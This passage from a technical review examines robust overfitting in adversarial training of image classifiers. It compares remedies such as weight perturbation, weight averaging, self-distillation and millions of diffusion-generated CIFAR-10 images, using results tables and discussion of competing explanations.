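| Weight perturbation | 58.48 → 57.65 | 0.83 | 50.70 → 50.32 | 0.38 |

Under AutoAttack, the network trained with loss scaling was much less robust than one given standard training, although loss scaling appeared to remove almost all robust overfitting under PGD. A small gap between the best and final checkpoints is therefore evidence of robustness only if the attack is strong. Yu and colleagues expected loss scaling to be vulnerable to certain attacks and used it only to test their explanation.

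Weight perturbation removed 94% of the gap under AutoAttack. It also reduced the share of training images with a very small loss (below 0.5) from more than 40% in standard adversarial training to 20%, according to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022).

Under all three accounts, keeping the loss from getting too small should help, because it prevents the network from fitting noisy labels completely and from memorising examples. In Fu and Wang's linearised model, it also keeps the attack from fading. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some examples, and training on those examples does harm.

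### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Weight perturbation comes from an earlier method that applies it to all training examples. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Each update has four steps:

1. Find an adversarial example for each image in the batch.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on these examples. In each layer, the shift may be at most a fixed fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights.
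3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights and take a training step.
4. Undo the shift.

Training this way favours weights around which the loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly raise it. Wu, Xia and Wang had noticed that standard adversarial training loses this flatness. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test set peaked at epoch 103. The loss around the weights was flat before the peak and became sharper afterwards. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on the training set but 43% on the test set.

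*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also found that flatness fell as soon as robust overfitting began, and that flatness correlated strongly with robustness across many trained models. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared flatness with three other complexity measures across networks, including some trained on random labels. Flatness most reliably predicted the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

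But a flat loss alone doesn't make a network robust. In Wu, Xia and Wang's comparison of training methods, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust test accuracy, because training stopped when robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that weight perturbation helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that large perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy.

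*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined self-distillation with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from many points in training. In the comparison by Dong, Xu and colleagues, the combination reduced the gap between best and final robust accuracy by 86% under PGD (from 7.72 to 1.09 points) and by 90% under AutoAttack (from 5.90 to 0.59 points).

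In Dong, Liu and Shang's tests, self-distillation with the fixed settings that Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommended removed only 59% of the robust overfitting. Weight averaging may account for much of the difference between this result and that of the full method, but the full method also uses a second teacher, a network trained without attacks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) combines self-distillation with weight averaging by taking its soft labels from a copy of the network whose weights are a moving average of those reached during training.

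Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that, contrary to earlier findings, data augmentation can significantly raise robust accuracy when training also averages the weights.

Flat solutions and averaged weights would make it harder to store details of individual images, limit the fitting of noisy labels and slow any return to the ordinary solution, so these remedies don't identify the cause of robust overfitting.

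### Millions of generated images

Researchers can change the amount of data without altering the labels or the training rule, which gives a different test of the explanations. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated up to 50 million new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. For CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model trained only on that dataset, so the new images did not draw on outside photographs.

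They trained Wide ResNets with 28 layers and width factor 10 for 400 epochs, using TRADES at a radius of 8/255. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, regardless of how many they had generated. In the main runs with generated data, 30% of these images were originals. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the number of images shown up to the best epoch, divided by the number of distinct images available.

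| Generated images | Best epoch | Best (%) | Final (%) | Gap | Average showings per image at the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 | 91 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 | 91 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 | 73 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 | 36 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 | 19 |
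| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 | 1 |

Training with 500,000 or more generated images eliminated robust overfitting and made the best checkpoint more robust. With 20 million images, final robust accuracy was 18.9 points higher than with none. About nine of those points came from closing the gap between the best and final checkpoints, and about ten from the improvement in the best checkpoint.

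In the first three rows, robustness peaked after each image had been used about 90 times on average. With 200,000 generated images, it peaked after slightly fewer uses per image, near the end of the run. If the pattern continued, a network trained with 500,000 generated images would start to overfit around epoch 1,000, long after these runs ended. Generated data may therefore postpone robust overfitting instead of preventing it. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for up to 2,400 epochs with 20 million images and saw no decline, but even in the longest run, each image was used only about six times on average.

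Li and Li's theory predicts that memorisation is delayed in proportion to the number of images. A fixed tangent kernel can produce a similar delay, because if the loss is an average over n examples, a direction whose eigenvalue doesn't grow with n takes time proportional to n to fit. So this delay can't distinguish memorisation from a return to ordinary training.

Some images were also repeated more often than the average. In the run with a million generated images, the network saw each original image about 120 times by the end, yet robustness did not fall. Frequent repetition of a minority of the images seems harmless when most of each batch is relatively new.

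On the noise account, the result shows that noisy labels do damage only if the network has time to fit them. Attacks should make generated images ambiguous too, so there is no obvious reason for the share of noisy labels to fall. The selection of images probably doesn't explain the lack of robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues filled the one-million set with the fifth of images in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but they used no such selection for the larger sets, which showed no robust overfitting either.

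Their runs without generated data still lost more than nine points, even though they used slight label smoothing and averaged the weights over only about the last 200 updates.

### Much longer training

Fu and Wang's account implies that robust accuracy keeps falling as training continues, which very long runs can test. In a separate pair of runs without generated data, Wang, Pang and colleagues compared 400 epochs with 800. The best checkpoint came at epoch 86 in the shorter run and epoch 88 in the longer one. Doubling the training time lowered final robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 44.89% to 44.58%.

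The two peaks came after almost the same number of passes through the data. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a cyclic learning-rate schedule, which normally stretches with the length of the run. If theirs did, the peaks came at different stages of the schedule, and repeating the images seems to have mattered more for the start of overfitting in these runs than the stage of the schedule did.

Dong, Liu and Shang trained even longer, with a constant learning rate. In a Wide ResNet of width factor 5, robust test error first fell, then rose as usual, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error only fell and then rose, and in a small network it fell throughout. They concluded that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time, which often occurs in ordinary training when many labels are wrong.

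The noise account predicts the second fall by analogy with ordinary training on noisy labels, but it doesn't explain in detail why continued fitting restores robustness. The fall is hard to explain as a return to ordinary training, which would make the network steadily more fragile. Li and Li's theorem doesn't predict it, because in the theorem long training ends at chance level under attack.

### Early stopping in current practice

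On CIFAR-10, the need for early stopping now depends mainly on the amount of data. Wang, Pang and colleagues still used early stopping by default, but described it as less important with generated images because the final checkpoint was about as good as the best one. Their strongest network, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The later record of 73.71% also relied mostly on generated images.

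Training without extra data still requires early stopping or one of the remedies above, as the recent experiments with Wasserstein distributionally robust training and the Muon optimiser showed.

The evidence on ImageNet is thinner. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected four high-performing models trained at a maximum-norm radius of 4/255: two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and the much newer ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. It also tested 17 models listed as of February 2025 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. RobustBench lists finished models, so we can't tell from it whether they would have lost robustness with more training. The ImageNet runs of Rice and colleagues started from already trained ResNet-50s, so they are a poor guide to modern networks trained from scratch.

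*VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models in each of its categories were between 4.6 and 15.1 points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model.
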